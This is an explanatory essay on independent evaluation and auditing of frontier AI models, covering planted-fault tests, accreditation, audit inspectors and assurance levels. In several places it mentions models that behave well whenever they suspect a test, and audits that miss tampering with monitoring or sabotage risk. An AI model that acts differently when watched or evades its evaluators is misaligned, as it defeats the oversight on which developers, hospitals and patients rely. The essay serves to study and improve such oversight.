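The organiser should include some models and transcripts without faults, because an evaluator that flagged everything would find all 20 faults. It should also hide which job is the test, since people try harder when they know someone is marking them. Hiding the test is difficult if every evaluation begins with months of negotiation. A developer could instead help the organiser slip altered transcripts into a real evaluation, as long as someone tells the evaluator before it writes its report.

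A good result shows that the evaluator can find the kinds of faults the organiser thought of. A real model may have others.

### Estimating what two teams missed

Nobody knows how many faults a real model has, but two teams working separately can estimate the number from the overlap in their findings. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

Suppose team A finds 12 faults and team B finds 10, with six on both lists. Team A found six of team B's ten, which suggests that it finds about 60% of all faults. If its 12 faults are 60% of the total, there are about 20. The teams found 16 different faults between them (12 + 10 − 6), so there are about four that neither team found.

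This method works only if the faults team B found were no easier for team A to find than the rest. In practice, both teams tend to find the obvious faults and miss the hard ones, so the overlap is larger than chance would produce and the estimate is too low.

Suppose the model has 30 faults. Teams that found 12 and 10 of them independently would share four on average (12 × 10 / 30). If both teams find the obvious faults and the overlap rises to six, the formula gives a total of 20 (12 × 10 / 6). This implies that the teams missed four faults, when they actually missed 14. A fault that neither team's methods can detect doesn't affect the estimate, however dangerous it is.

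The estimate is also imprecise because the numbers are so small, and an overlap of five would have given a total of 24. It is best treated as a rough minimum. If even that minimum suggests that both teams missed several serious faults, the evaluation needs more work.

### Peer review

In a peer review, other specialists judge whether an evaluator's methods and evidence support its conclusions. METR lists six reviews that it published between October 2025 and November 2026, all of developers' own reports or methods. One of them covers Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) thought the evidence was generally clear but found the reasoning weak in several places. It disagreed mainly about the alignment tests, which it feared might have missed problems because the model recognised that it was being tested.

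Reviewers can spot a bad argument in a report, but they can't easily tell what the report leaves out. They may also be lenient, because the field is small and the people they criticise may soon review their work.

In its work at OpenAI, for example, Transluce is examining the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models after their initial training. OpenAI runs these tests itself, but someone reviewing an outside evaluator's tests would also need to ask whether they measure what their designers intended and which kinds of bad behaviour they would miss.

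According to OpenAI's announcement, which thezvi quotes, Transluce gets the tools and computing power to run its own tests, so it can do more than comment on documents. The most convincing check would be to train a model to misbehave and see whether OpenAI's tests caught it, but it is unclear whether Transluce is allowed to do this.

OpenAI chooses which models Transluce sees, so the review may miss a weakness that shows up only in other models. Transluce also can't publish what it finds about internal-only models. It can judge how good a test is, but it won't learn how the results influence release decisions until the follow-on assessment in early 2027.

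### Accreditation

An accreditation body checks an evaluator's competence and independence and formally recognizes it if it passes. Other industries have used international accreditation standards for decades, and several of those standards could apply to AI.

| Standard | Whom it covers | Possible use in AI |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Evaluators that run tests on models |
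| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that audit and certify management systems | Auditors of a developer's safety procedures |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | The same auditors, with added requirements specific to AI |
| ISO/IEC 17043 | Organisers of proficiency tests | Whoever plants the faults |
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Whoever accredits the evaluators |

A laboratory accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 has to show that its staff are competent, its methods are valid and it acts impartially. It also has to compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can. An AI evaluator could meet these requirements for a test of hacking skill, but would struggle to meet them for a test of whether a model is deceiving its developer, because researchers have not yet agreed on a valid method.

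The 2025 standard ISO/IEC 42006 is the most specific to AI, but it covers audits of a company's management processes. An auditor checks whether the company has suitable processes for handling AI risks, such as assigning responsibility and keeping records, so a company could pass and still release a dangerous model.

Brundage and colleagues propose a separate accreditation programme for auditors of frontier AI, with different tiers and endorsements for specialties. Specialties make sense because an organisation that is excellent at biology may know little about computer security. If each accreditation applied only to named kinds of work, a hospital relying on a test could see whether the evaluator was qualified to run it.

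### The American audit regulator

Accreditation usually involves scheduled visits and an agreed list of requirements. A public inspector can also examine the files from a particular job. The best-known example is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

Before 2002, American audit firms mostly checked one another through peer review. In January 2002, weeks after the energy company Enron went bankrupt, Deloitte gave Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, a clean review. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) a few months later. The board is a non-profit corporation that answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and listed companies and brokers pay for it through a compulsory fee.

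The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and smaller ones at least once every three years. It can fine a firm or ban it from auditing listed companies. It publishes the faults it finds in individual audits, without naming the clients, but keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes them within a year. This gives firms a reason to fix problems quickly, but investors may never learn what the problems were.

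#### Did inspections improve audits?

The evidence suggests that PCAOB inspections improved audits, though nobody has run an experiment like Gujarat's. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some in countries that let the inspectors in and others in countries that refused. Auditors who could face an inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulation. But countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, which weakens the comparison.

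*The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market between 2001 and 2008. They were of lower quality on average than the auditors that stayed, and their former clients later received stricter audits. Inspections may therefore have worked partly by driving out lower-quality auditors.

In 2024, the inspectors still judged that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinions in 39% of the audits they inspected, down from 46% the year before. The inspectors deliberately pick risky audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. Even so, more than 20 years of inspections have not made auditing reliable.

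#### A counterpart for AI

Brundage and colleagues want governments to create a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors". The government would have the final say over its standards, and it could revoke an evaluator's accreditation. They hope a body outside the civil service could keep up with the industry.

Cotra's comparison with accountants suggests that the main difficulty is that AI evaluators have no settled rules for their hardest questions. An AI inspector could start with easier ones, such as whether an evaluator ran the tests it reported, kept its records, declared its conflicts of interest and secured its systems. It could also require evaluators to report serious incidents within days. Under that rule, Irregular would have had to tell the inspector as well as its customers in July, and Google's opinion about disclosure would have mattered less.

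Creating such a body would take legislation. Brundage and colleagues suggest that, in the meantime, AI companies, donors, investors and insurers pay for independent studies of how good the audits are and publish the results.

### California's registry and framework

California has gone further than the federal government. Governor Newsom signed SB 813, on independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, on the registry of AI auditors.

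Under a 2025 draft of AB 1405, auditors would enrol with a state agency, which would publish their details and let people report misconduct. An early draft of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some claims for injury or damage. California's legislators often amend bills heavily, so these drafts show what was first proposed and are not a guide to the duties in the signed laws.

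A registry of auditors helps mainly by making them easier to find and complain about. But if the state enrols anyone who fills in the form, a hospital may mistake registration for a mark of quality. Verification organisations could provide a stronger check, but only if someone tests their competence and can remove those that fail. This testing would matter more if certification provided a legal defence, because a patient harmed by a certified model could then lose in court because of a carelessly issued certificate.

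### Where does the checking stop?

If evaluators need an inspector, the inspector may need one too, and so on without end. But if each layer rechecks a tenth of the layer below at the same cost per item, all the extra layers together add only about 11% to the cost of the original work.

More layers of checking don't necessarily make the result more reliable. An inspector trained by the evaluators it inspects may share their blind spots, and so may whoever inspects the inspector. Shared software can also spread the same errors through several layers. Anthropic says that when it tested OpenAI's models in 2025, it relied partly on an agent built on its own model, Claude, and partly on Claude's summaries of the results. Anyone who used Claude to check that work might have repeated Claude's mistakes.

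The chain therefore has to end with something other than another inspector. There are four main candidates.

**Legal accountability** makes a court the final check on evaluators. A hospital that relied on a negligent report could sue the evaluator, and a judge would decide who was right. Judges know less about AI than evaluators do and depend on expert witnesses, so their authority comes from the law rather than from expertise. Courts act slowly, usually after the harm, and a small evaluator may be unable to pay for the damage. Legal accountability is best suited to clear breaches, such as inventing results or hiding a security failure.

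**Mutual checking** replaces the chain with a circle, in which evaluators and developers check each other and rivals check one another. Anthropic discovered Irregular's mistake this way. It has also discussed having METR independently review the incidents, with access to all the transcripts. But mutual checking can fail badly when all the checkers have the same interests, as Deloitte's clean review of Arthur Andersen shows. It works better if some checkers gain from finding faults, as a rival developer or an insurer might.

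If evidence is reproducible, any competent person can repeat the work, so readers don't have to trust a particular checker. A hospital can't rerun a hacking test itself, but it can be somewhat reassured if many others could and none has found an error. This works well for scores on open-weight models but badly for investigations inside a company, because the evidence is confidential. Secure enclaves can help with fixed tests, but not with an interview or a judgement about a model's motives.

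Publication lets people who were never appointed as checkers find mistakes. Irregular's fault came to light only after OpenAI had published news of the Hugging Face attack. But a published document can look better checked than it is. OpenAI drew on the outside investigators' report for its own account of the attack and published the two together. According to Redwood Research, the investigators had not seen OpenAI's account before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

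Where the chain of checks on evaluators should end depends on the claim. Other evaluators can rerun a capability score. Security claims need inspection and legal penalties, because an outsider can't safely test them by trying to steal a model. A court can't settle whether a model is deceptive when scientists haven't settled how to tell, so the best available check on those judgements is probably for evaluators to review each other's work. They should publish their disagreements instead of settling on one verdict.

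### Capture and barriers to entry

An inspector can fall under the influence of the firms it inspects. Between 2015 and 2017, the audit firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. It got them through people it had hired from the PCAOB and someone who still worked there. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

An AI inspector would be more exposed to this danger because so few people have the right skills. Its first staff would probably come from METR, Apollo Research, UK AISI or the AI companies, and many would expect to return. Long cooling-off periods would be as hard to apply to them as to evaluators. The inspector could instead have two staff members with different backgrounds choose which jobs to examine, and keep the choice secret until the visit.

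Politicians can weaken an inspector too. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the Senate did not agree to the change. Guaranteed funding would make it harder to cut an AI inspector's budget, but Congress could still abolish the inspector.

Strict rules can also keep new evaluators out. Established evaluators are likely to help write the requirements, and they may sincerely believe that everyone should work as they do. METR can afford a head of security and regular outside tests, while a university group in Nairobi probably can't. If that group gives up, the field loses people who might notice problems that METR misses.

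Having few evaluators is a security risk. Four of the largest developers used Irregular, so one faulty test environment affected models from all of them. With more evaluators, each mistake would affect fewer models, although some new ones might make more mistakes.

The requirements should therefore depend on what an evaluator handles. A group that tests public models through an ordinary account needs to be competent and honest about its methods, but it has few secrets to protect. It could qualify by passing an inexpensive proficiency test. Anyone who runs an unreleased model with its safeguards off should first have to pass an inspection of the test environment, whatever their reputation.

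## How much trust a clean report justifies

Even a competent, independent and well-inspected evaluator can't give the hospital a guarantee. According to a lecture on the University of Cambridge website, people need trust precisely because all guarantees are incomplete. The hospital therefore has to decide how far to rely on a favourable report, and it can rely on one too little or too much.

In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. A hospital can give or withhold its trust in an AI developer, but whether the developer is trustworthy depends on its honesty, competence and reliability. Pollsters can measure trust by asking people, but trustworthiness is much harder to establish, partly because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. Other people's trust is also poor evidence of trustworthiness, because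 even if 50,000 customers like a product, all of them may be wrong.

In another talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill says the proper aim is "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust", rather than simply more trust. By that standard, an evaluation is equally successful whether it leads the hospital to reject a dangerous model or adopt a safe one. O'Neill also thinks people usually need to judge a particular claim, not an institution's overall character. The hospital has to judge whether one version of one model will summarise patient records without inventing an allergy, not whether Anthropic is trustworthy in general.

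### What should change in the reader's mind

In this example, 200 of 1,000 models have a serious fault, so before reading any report, the hospital should put the chance that a given model is faulty at 20%. An evaluator tests every model, detects 70% of the faults and wrongly flags 5% of the sound models. In the lower half of the table, companies suppress half of the adverse findings, and readers see a clean report instead.

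| Report that readers see | Faulty models | Sound models | Chance that a model with this report is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no suppression | 60 | 760 | 7% |
| Adverse, no suppression | 140 | 40 | 78% |
| Clean, with suppression | 130 | 780 | 14% |
| Adverse, with suppression | 70 | 20 | 78% |

An honest clean report cuts the risk by almost two-thirds. If companies suppress adverse reports, more than half of that benefit disappears. The adverse reports that are published keep their full value, so the hospital can take them seriously even if it suspects that companies have withheld others.

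Suppressing adverse findings would do less damage if the hospital knew which evaluations had started but never been reported. In this example only adverse findings go missing, so a model with a missing report has a 78% chance of being faulty, and the chance for a model with a clean report returns to 7%. This strengthens the case for announcing every evaluation when it starts.

### The missing numbers

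Nobody knows any of these inputs for frontier AI. Evaluators have examined few models in depth, and people disagree about which faults are serious, so there is no reliable estimate of how many models are faulty. If half of all models were faulty, a model with a clean report from the same evaluator would still have a 24% chance of being faulty. If only 5% were, the chance would be less than 2%. Two readers who agree about the quality of a report can therefore still disagree about whether to use the model.

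Tests with planted faults could measure an evaluator's detection rate, but only for the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. If the evaluator in the example detected 40% of faults instead of 70%, a clean report would leave a 14% chance of a fault, the same as if half the bad news were suppressed. The rate probably also varies a lot between faults. A model that often gets drug doses wrong is easy to catch, while one that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could escape detection almost every time.

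False alarms matter less to someone reading a clean report. Raising their rate from 5% to 20% would increase the remaining risk only from about 7% to 9%. But it would make adverse reports much less reliable, because more than half of the models that received one would be sound.

The suppression rate is the hardest to estimate, but outsiders can at least ask whether the contract allowed the developer to block publication.

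The hospital shouldn't treat 7% as an estimate for any real model, but it can use the calculation to decide what to ask the evaluator: which faults the evaluator looked for, how often it finds them when they are there, and whether it could have published a bad result.

### Failures too rare to find

Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3%.

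At a million comparable uses a day, a 0.3% failure rate would mean 3,000 failures a day. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but 1,000 clean tests can't show that. The evaluator would need about three million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one failure a day.

The tests must also be independent. If an evaluator runs ten prompts 100 times each, and failure depends mainly on the prompt, the 1,000 runs amount to only about ten independent tests. If all ten are clean, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 26%.

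Real use may differ from the tests in ways that make even the 0.3% bound too optimistic. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) explains that testers try a finite set of inputs while users can type anything, so a test will almost never match a real situation exactly. Doctors' notes contain abbreviations, spelling mistakes and unusual drug combinations that the evaluator may not have included. Attackers are a bigger problem because they search for inputs that make a model fail, and a failure rate measured on ordinary prompts does not predict how often they will succeed.

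Formal verification avoids the problem of finite tests by proving mathematically that a system has some property for every possible input. Tausch and colleagues give the example of a program that invests customers' money, called a robo-adviser, and provably never recommends a risky portfolio to a cautious customer. This works because programmers can write the rule as a formula. Nobody knows how to write "never gives a patient harmful advice" as a formula, so the hospital has to rely on tests.

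### The four assurance levels

A report can be right about the model and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several kinds. An auditor may examine a well-behaved flagship model while a riskier research model runs elsewhere in the company. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may still contribute to harm as part of a larger automated system. A company may secure its public service but leave its model weights poorly protected. At least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen.

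Their AI Assurance Levels indicate how many such errors an audit can rule out. The costs in the table are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Work and cost | Example of what a reader could conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, mainly through an API; $300,000 to $600,000 | A three-week test found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment |
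| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal documents and staff interviews; $1 million or more | The auditor repeated the company's own capability tests successfully, and the company followed its release rules for this model | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access to every model and the right to examine anything; several million dollars a year | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; compromised chips |
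| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, including surprise inspections; several million dollars a year | The company is keeping to agreed limits on dangerous training, even if it has tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The biggest practical difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 is how much the auditor takes on trust. An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of what the company tells it, while an AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself and checks that the model it tested is the one customers get. METR's ten-business-day evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 resembles AAL-1. Its later study of AI research at Anthropic had the duration, internal access and interviews of AAL-2, but it focused on one question, so it doesn't support an AAL-2 conclusion about the company as a whole.

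Brundage and colleagues consider the upper two levels not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. To rule out a secret training run, an auditor has to account for how all the company's chips have been used, and reliable methods for this are still at the research stage. AAL-4 also requires records that nobody can alter unnoticed, and auditors would take apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering. This would be excessive for a hospital's chatbot, but Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

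In January 2026, they guessed that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

### Too early for certificates

The UK AI Security Institute tests AI models for the British government. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the science of evaluation as "too nascent" for outside evaluations to certify that a system is safe. The institute wrote this before it took its current name in February 2025, and its view may have changed since.

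The institute's reasons are still sound. It didn't claim that its testers could draw out every capability a determined user could. It found that a model's performance varied greatly between different areas of hacking, so a low score in one area was little reassurance about the others. It also warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, because they don't mirror real use. METR's three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that measurement has, if anything, become harder.

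The institute's position is compatible with the lower assurance levels. An AAL-1 report states what one team found in a few weeks with a certain kind of access, while a safety certificate would be a promise about everything the team didn't test. The danger is that people shorten the report to "passed". O'Neill makes a similar point about school league tables, which parents can understand easily only because the compilers make doubtful assumptions, such as treating exam grades in every subject as equivalent.

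### Do labels and audits raise public trust?

Most patients will never read an evaluator's report. At best they will see a logo or a line saying that someone has checked the system. Researchers have tested how people respond to such signals. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) asked Swiss residents to rate AI systems before and after learning that the systems had a label. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) ran three experiments with fictional systems, such as one that screens job applicants. Tausch and colleagues asked people to imagine investing an inheritance through a robo-adviser.

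| Study | Participants | Comparison | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues | 302 | The same systems before and after receiving a label | Up 9.1 points out of 100 for high-stakes uses and 6.6 for low-stakes uses |
| de Almeida and colleagues, largest experiment | 846 | Systems with and without a label | Trust in the system's competence averaged 5.06 out of 7 with a label and 4.27 without |
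| Tausch and colleagues | 520 | Robo-advisers with a certificate, a formal proof or neither | Almost none |

The two positive results probably overstate the effect of labels on trust. Scharowski and colleagues had no control group, and their participants rated the same systems twice in a 15-minute survey, so many could have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. In the largest experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, participants who saw no label read a notice that the system had not received one. Part of the difference may therefore come from suspicion of the unlabelled system. In two smaller experiments, with 128 and 232 people, de Almeida and colleagues also found that labels raised trust.

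Participants trusted the adviser no more when it had a mathematical proof, although a proof is much stronger evidence than a certificate. The median investment was higher with the proven adviser, at €65,000 against €50,000, but the study reports this only as a descriptive difference. News that an investment had succeeded or failed influenced trust far more, which is understandable, although one lucky investment is weak evidence of an adviser's quality.

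These experiments cannot show whether labels help people trust the right systems, because the systems were imaginary and had no real quality to judge. A better experiment would give some participants a sound system and others a faulty one, and measure whether an evaluator's report helped them tell the difference, counting increased trust in both systems as a bad result.

People also care about who does the checking. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study of AI labels, found that responsible authorities and personal experience were the two biggest sources of trust. In a Verasight poll of more than 1,600 people, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, respondents trusted the government twice as much as Anthropic to judge a model's safety. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, by Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, found very strong support for oversight of the most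 powerful AI systems among 2,000 American adults. These studies can help design an institution that people will accept, but they can't show which institution would judge models best.

*What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* (Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues) reports survey experiments on election audits with 2,000 Americans. How officials conducted an audit affected voters' confidence much more than what the audit found, unless it uncovered exceptionally large errors. Voters are right to care about the process, since a biased auditor's findings deserve little trust. But if AI customers react the same way, a company could gain their confidence with a respectable-looking evaluation almost regardless of the result.

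### The charge of unearned credibility

Critics can argue that outside evaluation does harm by making companies look safer than anyone has shown them to be. Some evidence supports this, such as the common but mistaken belief that METR had audited GPT-4. In one of the experiments by de Almeida and colleagues, adding a list of principles to a label raised trust further, although the list gave participants no test results. Some of the people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed worried that a label without accuracy figures could encourage "blind trust".

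Labels can also hurt companies that don't have them. In the largest experiment, participants who had seen a labelled system rated the competence of an unlabelled one at 3.92 out of 7, while those who had seen no label rated it at 4.21. Suspicion may be fair if a company has refused a test, but it would also hurt a start-up that couldn't get one.

Unearned credibility does the most damage when it replaces other precautions. Suppose the hospital's own checks catch half of all serious faults before they harm anyone. With no outside report, a model with a 20% chance of a serious fault has a 10% chance of a fault that the hospital misses. If the hospital sees a clean report from the system with suppression and keeps its own checks, that chance falls to 7%. If it drops its checks because of the report, the chance rises to 14%, and its patients are less safe than they would have been with no report.

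The best reply is that imperfect scrutiny still finds real faults. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) lists outside studies of biased algorithms in areas including online advertising, tenant screening, hiring, criminal justice and health. Many of these studies come from academics and journalists, who don't usually need a company's invitation. The studies are good evidence that outside scrutiny finds faults in general, but weaker evidence that it does so when the developer negotiates the terms of the evaluation. The safety problems that developers fixed after British and American government tests are more relevant to those negotiated evaluations.

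Scrutiny may also change what companies do before anyone finds a fault. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who expect an outside review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier. The AI Security Institute calls evaluations critical to encouraging companies' best efforts, even though it doesn't think they can certify safety. Neither source measures this effect. The cleaner factories in Gujarat show that scrutiny can change companies' behavior, but a regulator there could punish the worst offenders.

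O'Neill argues that audits should give institutions a reason to behave well and give the public evidence for deciding whom to trust. An evaluation can do the first without the second, as METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's internal monitoring did. The test was worth doing even though its public summary was thin, but it would be a mistake for a hospital to choose OpenAI on the strength of that summary.

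The charge therefore counts more against how companies advertise evaluations than against the evaluations themselves. A developer should cite an evaluation in its marketing only if the evaluator was free to publish a bad result, and should link to the evaluator's own account of what it didn't test.
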